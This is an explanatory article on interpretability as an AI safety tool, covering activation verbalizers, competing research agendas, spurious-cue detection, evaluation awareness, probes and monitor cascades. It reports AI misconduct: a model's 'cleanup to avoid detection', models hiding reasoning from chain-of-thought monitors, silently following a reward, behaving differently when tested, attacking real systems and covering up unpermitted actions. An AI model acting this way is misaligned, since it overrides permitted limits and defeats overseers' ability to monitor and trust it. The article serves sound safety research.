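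2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives them in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

They measure success by the share of variance explained:

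1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers' reconstructor scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text was missing a substantial part of the information in the activations.

The reward measures only reconstruction, so the description doesn't have to be readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a piece of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text ended. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. However, the verbalizer began by learning from another model's guesses, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

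The two copies might also develop a private code, with wording that carries information human readers cannot see. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They then tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. They returned to the couplet about the carrot, using Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its two outputs to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended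 the line on "mouse" or "house". They counted only about half the attempts as successful, and some of the lines were odd.

Steering of this kind might simply push the model towards the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no number. The behaviour itself is fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

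### Statements the activations do not support

The descriptions also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by checking the descriptions' claims about the input against the text. A substantial share were false, and further training did not reduce that share. One description falsely stated that a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions in the text.

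In principle, the reconstructor could be used to detect a false claim, because deleting a false claim should not make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that a verbalizer described one action by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "cleanup to avoid detection". A verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer a motive that the activations do not contain, as a person would on seeing someone delete a log. In this case, researchers also found that internal patterns for concealment were active at the time, which supports the description.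 Without such evidence, a verbalizer's description of a motive is a hypothesis to test.

### What reading the text costs

A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each position it describes, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A chain of thought already exists, so a monitor only has to read it. OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought and actions in all of its work that involves tools.

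A developer could therefore monitor every chain of thought and translate activations only where something looks suspicious. However, this plan could miss reasoning that the model never wrote down, because it would not look suspicious. Internal methods that need less compute, such as probes or the Jacobian lens, could cover more of the traffic, though each would miss some things.

As long as models write out their reasoning, a safety team can use the chain of thought to study far more behaviour than it could by other means. But how well this works can change with each release. The share of medium-length chains of thought that the model could shape on request nearly quadrupled from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could not use a detection rate measured on Sol to determine how many cases the same monitor would miss on Astra.

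## What have AI safety researchers meant by interpretability?

AI safety researchers adopted the word interpretability along with most of its existing meanings. Some used it for anything that helps people supervise a system, including a saliency map or a simpler model. Others used it for reading a network's internals to find out whether the network was deceiving its developers. Researchers still use the word both ways, and evidence of interpretability in one sense may be almost useless as evidence of it in the other.

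### Interpretability as assurance

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Building safe artificial intelligence*, which divided technical safety work into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system a goal that matches what its designers want. Robustness means keeping it safe when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means being able to monitor and control it once it is running. Ortega and Maini's group placed interpretability under assurance, as a form of monitoring.

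A bank's fraud model could have all three kinds of problem. If training penalised missed fraud so heavily that the model blocks honest customers, its specification is at fault. If thieves can get past it by splitting one payment into five, it lacks robustness. If the bank's staff cannot tell that either is happening, they lack assurance. Interpretability helps them notice a problem, but they have to fix it by other means.

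Rudner and Toner use the same division in their 2021 brief for policymakers, where they present interpretability as a means to assurance. Their broad definition covers both understanding the decisions of existing systems and designing systems whose decisions are easy to understand, and they use "explainability" as a synonym. Part of their argument is about how institutions review decisions. A rejected job candidate can sue, a bank customer can ask about a low credit limit, and a soldier can explain their actions to a court-martial. In each case, someone has to be able to find out how the decision was made and compare it with a standard, which isn't possible if a model made the decision and nobody can explain it.

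Rudner and Toner illustrate the available methods with saliency maps and feature visualization. A saliency map for a picture of a German Shepherd might highlight the large muzzle, which distinguishes dogs from cats. Another map suggests that a network recognises a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. They find such maps informative but limited, because the maps do not show what would have changed the network's answer. For example, the highlighted ocean does not show whether the network would recognise the same boat on a trailer. Feature visualization suggests that early layers respond to lines and later ones to objects, but this does not help an operator judge whether the classifier is accurate, fair or reliable.

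Given these gaps, Rudner and Toner, citing Rudin, advise using simpler, inherently interpretable models whenever possible. This is still good advice for credit scores or hospital admissions, but it is much less useful to a company that sells a general-purpose language model, which no simple model can yet replace.

### Looking inside for deception

The second use began with a worry about those systems. Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that a trained network might pursue an objective of its own. If it understood that training would change this objective, it might behave well until training ended. They called this deceptive alignment. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety.

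Later in 2019 Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Olah co-wrote the 2017 article that popularised feature visualization. In Hubinger's account, Olah hoped that developers could audit a network's internals before deploying it and catch problems that its behaviour did not reveal. They might also examine networks during development to learn which design choices lead to bad results. More unusually, he hoped they could use a network as a microscope, by training it on data and then reading what it had learned about the world, without letting it act.

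Researchers were looking inside networks long before this. According to Barez and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton was finding neurons that encoded recognisable concepts in 1986. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues inspected a language network by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Those researchers mostly wanted to know what networks learn. Olah and Hubinger wanted to audit models for deception, which is more demanding because a model's behaviour may be designed to mislead the auditor.

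Their approach also pointed away from simple models. Hubinger reports Olah's guess that as networks become more capable than very simple models, they first get harder to read, because their concepts are muddled, and then easier, as their concepts sharpen. Beyond human ability they might get harder to read again, as they acquire concepts that people lack. If that were right, a weaker model would not always be easier to read. But this was a conjecture about image networks and future systems, and the later trouble with mixed neurons shows how difficult it has been to find the range of ability in which networks are readable.

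### Twenty reasons for one kind of research

By 2022, people had given many reasons for studying networks' internals, and Neel Nanda collected about twenty of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. A theory of impact is an account of how work would lead to a desired result, in this case safer AI. Nanda's list includes auditing for deception, giving regulators something to require, improving the feedback people use in training, forecasting sudden jumps in ability, and Olah's microscope. It also includes the modest hope that understanding networks would make other safety researchers more productive.

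These aims require very different things from the same research. An explanation meant to help a colleague think of a better experiment only has to be suggestive, and a mistake wastes an afternoon. A regulator needs a result that an outside party can reproduce. An auditor certifying that a model is not deceptive needs to know that the method would have found any deception present, which requires some idea of how much of the network the method covers.

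Another item on the list is to use interpretability tools in training, by penalising a network when a tool detects something bad. Training could lower the penalty by removing the bad computation, but it could also move the computation to where the tool does not detect it. A tool that works well for auditing might therefore become useless once developers train against it. Whether interpretability "works" depends on which item on the list the speaker has in mind.

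### What "mechanistic" adds

Olah and his collaborators called their approach mechanistic interpretability, and the adjective soon became as ambiguous as the noun. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of it:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research has to make a causal claim.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to a particular movement and its members.
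- In the broad cultural sense, it covers the whole field of interpretability.

Suppose a linguist trains a probe to read grammatical number, singular or plural, from a language model's activations. This work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. It is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if the linguist also changes the activations and shows that the model's verbs change to match. In the narrow cultural sense, whether it is mechanistic depends on the linguist's professional circle, not the experiment. In the broad cultural sense, even LIME would qualify, although it doesn't use activations.

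Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models for years before a separate community formed under the label "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues describe a productive period in the earlier community's work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover syntactic categories, sentence length and other properties from a layer's activations. They also describe a dispute about whether attention patterns are enough to explain a model. NLP researchers eventually adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work, so it came to cover the whole field.

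Barez and colleagues themselves require both engagement with internals and causal claims, so their survey uses the narrow technical sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are stricter still. They define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out the four conditions, and the induction head makes a good test case for them:

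- Model-level: the explanation is about the network, not about the system around it, such as the method that picks tokens from its probabilities. An induction head is part of the network.
- Ontic: the explanation refers to real entities inside the model. Researchers can point to the head and switch it off.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect, where a correlation or a general law would not be enough. Researchers can follow each step from the earlier "Mrs" to the higher score for "Okafor".
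- Falsifiable: it yields predictions that could fail, such as the one about names outside the training data.

A feature from a sparse autoencoder less clearly meets the second condition. Many features change when researchers retrain the dictionary, so a given feature may be a product of the dictionary rather than a real part of the model. The definition is deliberately narrow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to separate mechanistic work from approaches such as concept-based interpretability, though they do not consider the other approaches useless.

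The strict senses matter for safety because a causal result can still explain little about a model. A team that makes a model more honest by steering it has met the causal requirement, but may not know what determines when the model lies.

### Six orientations

For a few years, most of the mechanistic community shared the goal of decomposing a network into understandable parts and working out how they fit together. According to Astral Codex Ten, after early dictionaries of features succeeded on a very small model in 2023, people hoped to find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, the methods had disappointed on real language models. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical uses such as lie detection.

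Researchers drew different conclusions from this. Barez and colleagues sort current work into six orientations and rate each on how soon it might have an impact, how well it scales to large models, and how well it would hold up against a model that tries to deceive:

| Orientation | Main focus | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures that do not need complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
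| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding, whatever it costs | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | How representations and abilities form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling later behaviour from training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery by automated pipelines | Short | Medium | Low |

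The ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared the six orientations on the same deceptive model. The "high" rating for ambitious work depends on that work succeeding, because a partial explanation of a model could miss deception in the unexplained part. The orientations can overlap. For example, an ambitious project may use automated tools.

### The ambitious position

Leo Gao, whose team trained OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, a program that lets an engineer pause software at any step and inspect everything in it. Without one, engineers add print statements, each of which returns a single piece of information. It can take many to correct a wrong assumption that a debugger would have exposed at once. Gao thinks the difference matters most when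 rival explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be scheming.

He also argues that future systems will probably look very different from today's, so safety research should aim for knowledge that carries over to them. A probe tuned to one model is useful for as long as people use that model, but an understanding of how networks organise computation might stay useful for longer.

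Barez and colleagues recommend this orientation to anyone whose main goal is a long-term guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. Its measures of success are faithfulness and simulatability. It is the most ambitious orientation, but the evidence that it can succeed comes mostly from small, controlled settings. Gao's team could predict a failure by reading a circuit, but only in sparse models that are far too computationally inefficient to scale up to the systems that worry safety researchers most.

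### The pragmatic position

Nanda came to think that the field should stop waiting for complete understanding. In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team starts from a theory of how its work could make AGI safer, or from a setting that looks useful under several such theories. It then judges progress on proxy tasks, which are problems researchers can measure today that resemble the one they ultimately care about. In one such task, researchers test which methods can extract a secret from a model that has learned to conceal it.

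The strongest reason for working this way is that researchers can test whether a method extracts the secret, whereas they can easily be fooled by a beautiful explanation they found themselves. Comparing their methods with simpler ones also keeps them from overrating their own. For instance, when the team discusses using a model's internals to influence training, it stresses that developers can often just get better data, and that researchers must always compare their methods with this option.

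Google DeepMind's researchers consider interpretability good at producing qualitative insights, including surprising ones, but weak at being complete or precise. They therefore choose aims that do not require high confidence in a full explanation. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was sabotaging them or was confused, because sabotage would call for a far more serious response. The researchers want to collect evidence for and against each explanation of that one action. They call this narrow incrimination, and it is much easier than universal exoneration, which would require proving that a model is aligned with its developers' intentions in every situation.

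Their other aims include probes that need little compute to watch for dangerous actions, and support for other safety methods. For example, if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers might use steering to suppress that recognition and see how the model then acts. The team does not expect interpretability to solve safety alone. Interpretability tends to fail in different places from the usual tools, so it can be valuable even if it is imperfect.

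In the process, the team has broadened what it calls interpretability. Much of the behaviour that interests it happens over thousands of tokens of written reasoning, whereas most mechanistic methods examine the computation behind a single token. One method it has supervised treats each sentence of a chain of thought as a step and tests it by resampling. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40 of 100 continuations that start just before a sentence, and in 90 of 100 that start just after it. The sentence then probably matters a great deal. This is a causal experiment, but it doesn't examine the network's internals, so it fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's model-level condition and the first of Barez's two criteria. The team also counts it as interpretability when a language model is used to search training transcripts for odd behaviour.

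The weak point of this position is the choice of proxy. A model trained to hide a word may hide it differently from how a future model would hide a plan, so success in uncovering the word could create misplaced confidence about uncovering the plan. Researchers who pursue ambitious interpretability would say that we must understand both mechanisms to know whether the comparison holds.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

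Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the group best known for the reverse-engineering programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's focus had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and generalise.

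Lindsey begins by arguing that reading what models write, which developers have relied on, is becoming less informative. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought, and OpenAI's similar findings on GPT-6 Astra. If more of the reasoning is missing from the text, monitors need to read activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then have to establish what caused the behaviour and explain it to the public, and their investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

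In Barez's scheme this is mostly pragmatic work, and it resembles Google DeepMind's plan to investigate single incidents. The announcement does not show that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons would support the shift even if full understanding were achievable in ten years, because the incidents are happening now. But the team that did most to promote the ambitious goal is moving its effort elsewhere, which leaves fewer people to find out whether that goal was realistic.

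### Training, self-report and automation

The four remaining orientations differ mainly in what they study or who produces the explanation. Rudner and Toner wrote in 2021 that fully understanding a system means knowing how the data and the learning algorithm shaped it, and whether training could have produced a different model. Developmental researchers study that question. They look for abrupt changes during training, called phase transitions, and try to match them to the formation of particular mechanisms. Researchers who work "across time" want to use the training record to forecast behaviour and to intervene before unwanted behaviour develops. Both groups need copies of the model saved throughout training, which outsiders can rarely obtain.

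Researchers working on introspection train models to report on their own workings, on the assumption that a model may have access to information about itself that is hard to recover from outside. Barez and colleagues suggest testing these reports by intervention. If a model reports that a fact drove its answer, changing that fact inside the model should change the answer. They consider self-reports useful for generating hypotheses but insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model with such an objective has an incentive to omit it.

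Automated interpretability uses other models to explain a model's features. In a standard pipeline, one language model writes a label for a feature. A second model is given only the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The pipeline scores the label by the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. This makes it possible to label millions of features, but a model with a systematic bias can repeat the same mistake across the whole dictionary of features. Barez and colleagues propose that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged.

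### Doubts about the whole approach

In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of networks and argued that too many studies judged results by whether they looked sensible. They called for methods that help engineers diagnose and debug real systems, and for benchmarks to test whether they do. Their objection is to standards of evaluation, so researchers could meet it without giving up any of their goals. The pragmatic insistence on measurable tasks is one way to meet it.

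Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the goal itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A large model may have hundreds of billions of parameters, and an explanation that a person could hold in mind would have to compress them enormously. They see no reason to expect that such an explanation exists. They think AI researchers should begin with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast a storm without following individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns, spread over many neurons, that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then adjust them.

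The compression argument is strongest against a complete account of a large model. It is weaker against an account of one behaviour, which may need only a small circuit, as closing a quotation mark did in Gao's sparse transformer. The argument therefore casts doubt on certifying that a model contains no deception anywhere, but it mostly doesn't apply to investigating a single incident. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject building up an explanation from small parts, but the alternative they recommend also works on activations, which makes it mechanistic in Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense.

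Barez and colleagues raise a doubt that applies to every camp. Many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and they write that this assumption is largely untested. A team could explain a behaviour correctly and still have no better way to prevent it than retraining on better data, which it could have done without the explanation. Each use of the word therefore needs its own test of success:

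| Who | What they mean by interpretability | Safety aim | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudner and Toner | Understanding a model's decisions, or choosing a model that makes this easy | Assurance for operators and institutions | Operators can tell whether a system works as intended and explain its unexpected decisions |
| Olah and Hubinger (2019) | Reading a network's internals | Catching deception or a wrong objective before deployment | An audit exposes a deceptive model that passes behavioural tests |
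| Gao | A complete causal account of a network | Ruling out harmful behaviour, with knowledge that carries over to new systems | People can predict behaviour from the account, and interventions confirm each part |
| Google DeepMind | Any study of a model that helps with a chosen safety problem | Explaining incidents, cheap monitoring and support for other safety methods | A method beats simpler ones on a realistic proxy task |
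| Lindsey | Studying a model's cognition at several levels, including its activations | Catching misalignment that the model does not write down, and tracing its causes | Monitors catch cases that readers of the text miss, and removing a suspected cause stops the behaviour |
| Developmental and across-time researchers | Studying how mechanisms form in training | Anticipating dangerous abilities and habits | Forecasts made early in training come true |
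| Introspective researchers | Training models to describe their own workings | Finding leads quickly | Interventions bear out what the model reports |
| Automated researchers | Explaining internals with other models | Covering large models | Labels predict new activations and pass human and causal checks |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Finding large-scale patterns in activations | Controlling traits such as honesty | Adjusting a pattern changes the trait reliably in new situations |

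## Can interpretability find a model's failures?

Safety teams look for failures at three points. Before a model's release, they search for problems that nobody has thought of. While people use the model, they watch for problems they already know about. After an incident, they try to find out why it happened. An explanation that helps with one of these jobs may be useless for another. Each job also has simpler tools that need only the model's inputs and outputs, so each use of interpretability is worth comparing with them.

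### Finding a failure nobody suspects

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad image classifier to see whether LIME would help people notice the fault. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, and answered again:

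| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some students may have improved just by looking at the pictures a second time, since every student saw the explanations and there was no comparison group. The two mistakes also made the cue easier to guess, and 12 students had suggested it before seeing the explanations. Someone who suspects snow can test the classifier on more huskies in snow without using LIME.

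Testing on new data exposed a fault in the same paper's newsgroup classifier without any explanation of its predictions. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts but on only 57.3% of a separate dataset about religion. Ribeiro's team also trained a version without many of the words that do not generalise, which scored lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the separate dataset, at 69.0%. Explanations were more useful for repairing the fault. Volunteers with no background in machine learning read LIME's lists of words and marked the ones to delete. After three rounds, about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the separate dataset, which the volunteers had never seen.

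In those experiments, the researchers knew about the fault beforehand. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one that had gone unnoticed. Clever Hans was a horse that people around 1900 believed could count, although he was responding to cues from the people around him. The team studied an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. For some horse pictures, the method attributed most of the output to the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source.

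About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same pictures gave almost the same answer with or without the tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked the tags for many years. The test pictures contained them too, so relying on them did not hurt a classifier's test results.

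Inspecting heatmaps one at a time can miss failures. Lapuschkin's team had inspected heatmaps for all 20 of the neural network's classes without noticing a problem in how it classified aeroplanes. They then grouped the heatmaps automatically by similarity, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the borders of the pictures. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures to fit. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

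Heatmaps were less necessary in another of the team's examples, a network that played a pinball video game. The network scored endlessly by nudging the table and never used the flippers. The heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, but anyone who watched the game could have seen that the network wasn't using them.

### When nobody knows what the cue is

Published successes do not show how many cues the same methods miss. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. For example, a tag might appear on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.

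To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on it if more than 85% of the answers switched to the class with the cue. A normal model had to switch its answer on fewer than 10% of the pictures.

They then compared each model's saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

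| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but often also when the model ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal for the models that ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag marked could easily conclude that the model relied on it when it didn't.

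A map of a picture without the tag cannot highlight the tag, and a developer who does not suspect tags has no reason to choose pictures that contain one. Adebayo's team found that the maps of ordinary pictures showed no clear sign of a problem. Even someone looking for the blurred background had difficulty detecting it. Concept activation vectors raised fewer false alarms, and they detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts. But the vectors missed the blur, and tests of ordinary medical concepts did not reveal any of the cues.

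The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious cue. For classifiers that did rely on one, the median answers were:

| What participants saw | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
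|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less willing to recommend the bad classifier, but only those who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. Like Adebayo's team, it compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with those of models that do not, but a developer with a single suspect model usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

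Snow, tags and padding are easy to recognise as irrelevant once a map highlights them, as asthma was for the doctors who read the pneumonia model. A blurred background is less obviously irrelevant. When a developer suspects a cue, the best test is to add it and count how many of the model's answers change. Adebayo's team used this test to establish which models relied on the cue, and it requires no access to a model's internals.

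### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave well on a test because it represents its situation as a test. Good results are then weak evidence about how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers call this representation evaluation awareness, whether or not the model's output mentions it.

In 2025 Anthropic studied evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed such features by steering. Hua, who has worked on a similar project, says they used directions from sparse autoencoders and from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a real scenario and one introducing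 a fictional one. With these features suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more often.

Transcripts can show that a model mentions a test, but not what it would have done if it had not suspected one. That question mattered for Sonnet 4.5 because, according to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research tested the model before release and could not rule out that its low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness.

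The experiment is still hard to interpret, because a model also needs a representation of suspicious content to recognise scams in ordinary use. Suppressing that representation could make the model behave worse without showing how it behaves when it is not being tested.

Anthropic faced this problem again with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful instructions from application developers. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than tests suggest. Or asking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real life. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right.

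The suppression also had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, which appears in the activations but not in the text. Mentions of the test fell more than this awareness did, so a developer who read only the transcripts would have overestimated how well the intervention worked. Examining the activations corrects that impression, but because some awareness remained, the experiment did not show how Opus 4.6 would behave without any.

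Upstox quotes Anthropic's judgement that evaluation awareness was not hiding important alignment problems in Opus 4.6. Anthropic based this on better tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in real use avoids the difficulties of steering, but it comes too late for a failure that must not happen even once. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely separate tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

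All these experiments examined suspicions that researchers already had, and could cover only situations that someone had thought to test. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not shown how badly Claude Mythos 5 would behave in a cybersecurity exercise. Its tests had never included an exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and had no permitted solution.

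### Watching for a known failure

A team that knows what it is looking for can collect labelled examples and train a probe to detect it. Running a probe takes little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. For a layer with 5,000 activations, a linear probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used probes to find high-stakes conversations and compared them with language models doing the same job. It also studied a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute selects cases for a more compute-intensive one to examine.

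Simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at this kind of task in the benchmark that Barez and colleagues cite, so the more serious alternative to a probe is a classifier that reads the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes with text classifiers on XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that both contain alarming words. Someone might ask how to kill a person or how to kill a frozen computer program. The best text classifier had an AUC of 0.728, where guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, so the activations contained useful information that simple text classifiers missed.

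The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that other people wrote in a different way. Without further training, the text classifier scored 0.640 there. The probes, one for each of four models, did as follows:

| Model | Probe's AUC | Lead over text classifier | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-7b | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| llama-8b | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| qwen-14b | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
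| qwen-32b | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

For llama-8b, the lead was small enough to be due to chance. The probes had learned to detect prompts that seem harmful, which worked on XSTest but caused many false alarms on harmless prompts designed to sound dangerous. On distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model, the same probes flagged between 38% and 68% of these harmless prompts.

The number of false alarms depends partly on the threshold, and the researchers used the probes' default setting. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probes would miss more harmful prompts. The text classifiers were also simple, using features such as single words, pairs of words or prompt length. A language model that reads the whole prompt would be a stronger comparison, though it would need more compute.

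### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the failure is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases:

| | Cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, just under 1%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 10,000 harmless cases.

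One way to cope with this is a cascade, in which a second monitor checks the first one's alarms. Suppose the second monitor examines the 10,098 alarms, confirms 95% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 94 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real, and the second monitor processes only 1% of the traffic. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both respond to alarming words, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

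The first stage does not have to use a model's internals. In 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

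### Explaining attacks on real systems

Anthropic had disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of secret information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation, as the models often claimed in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic revised this conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

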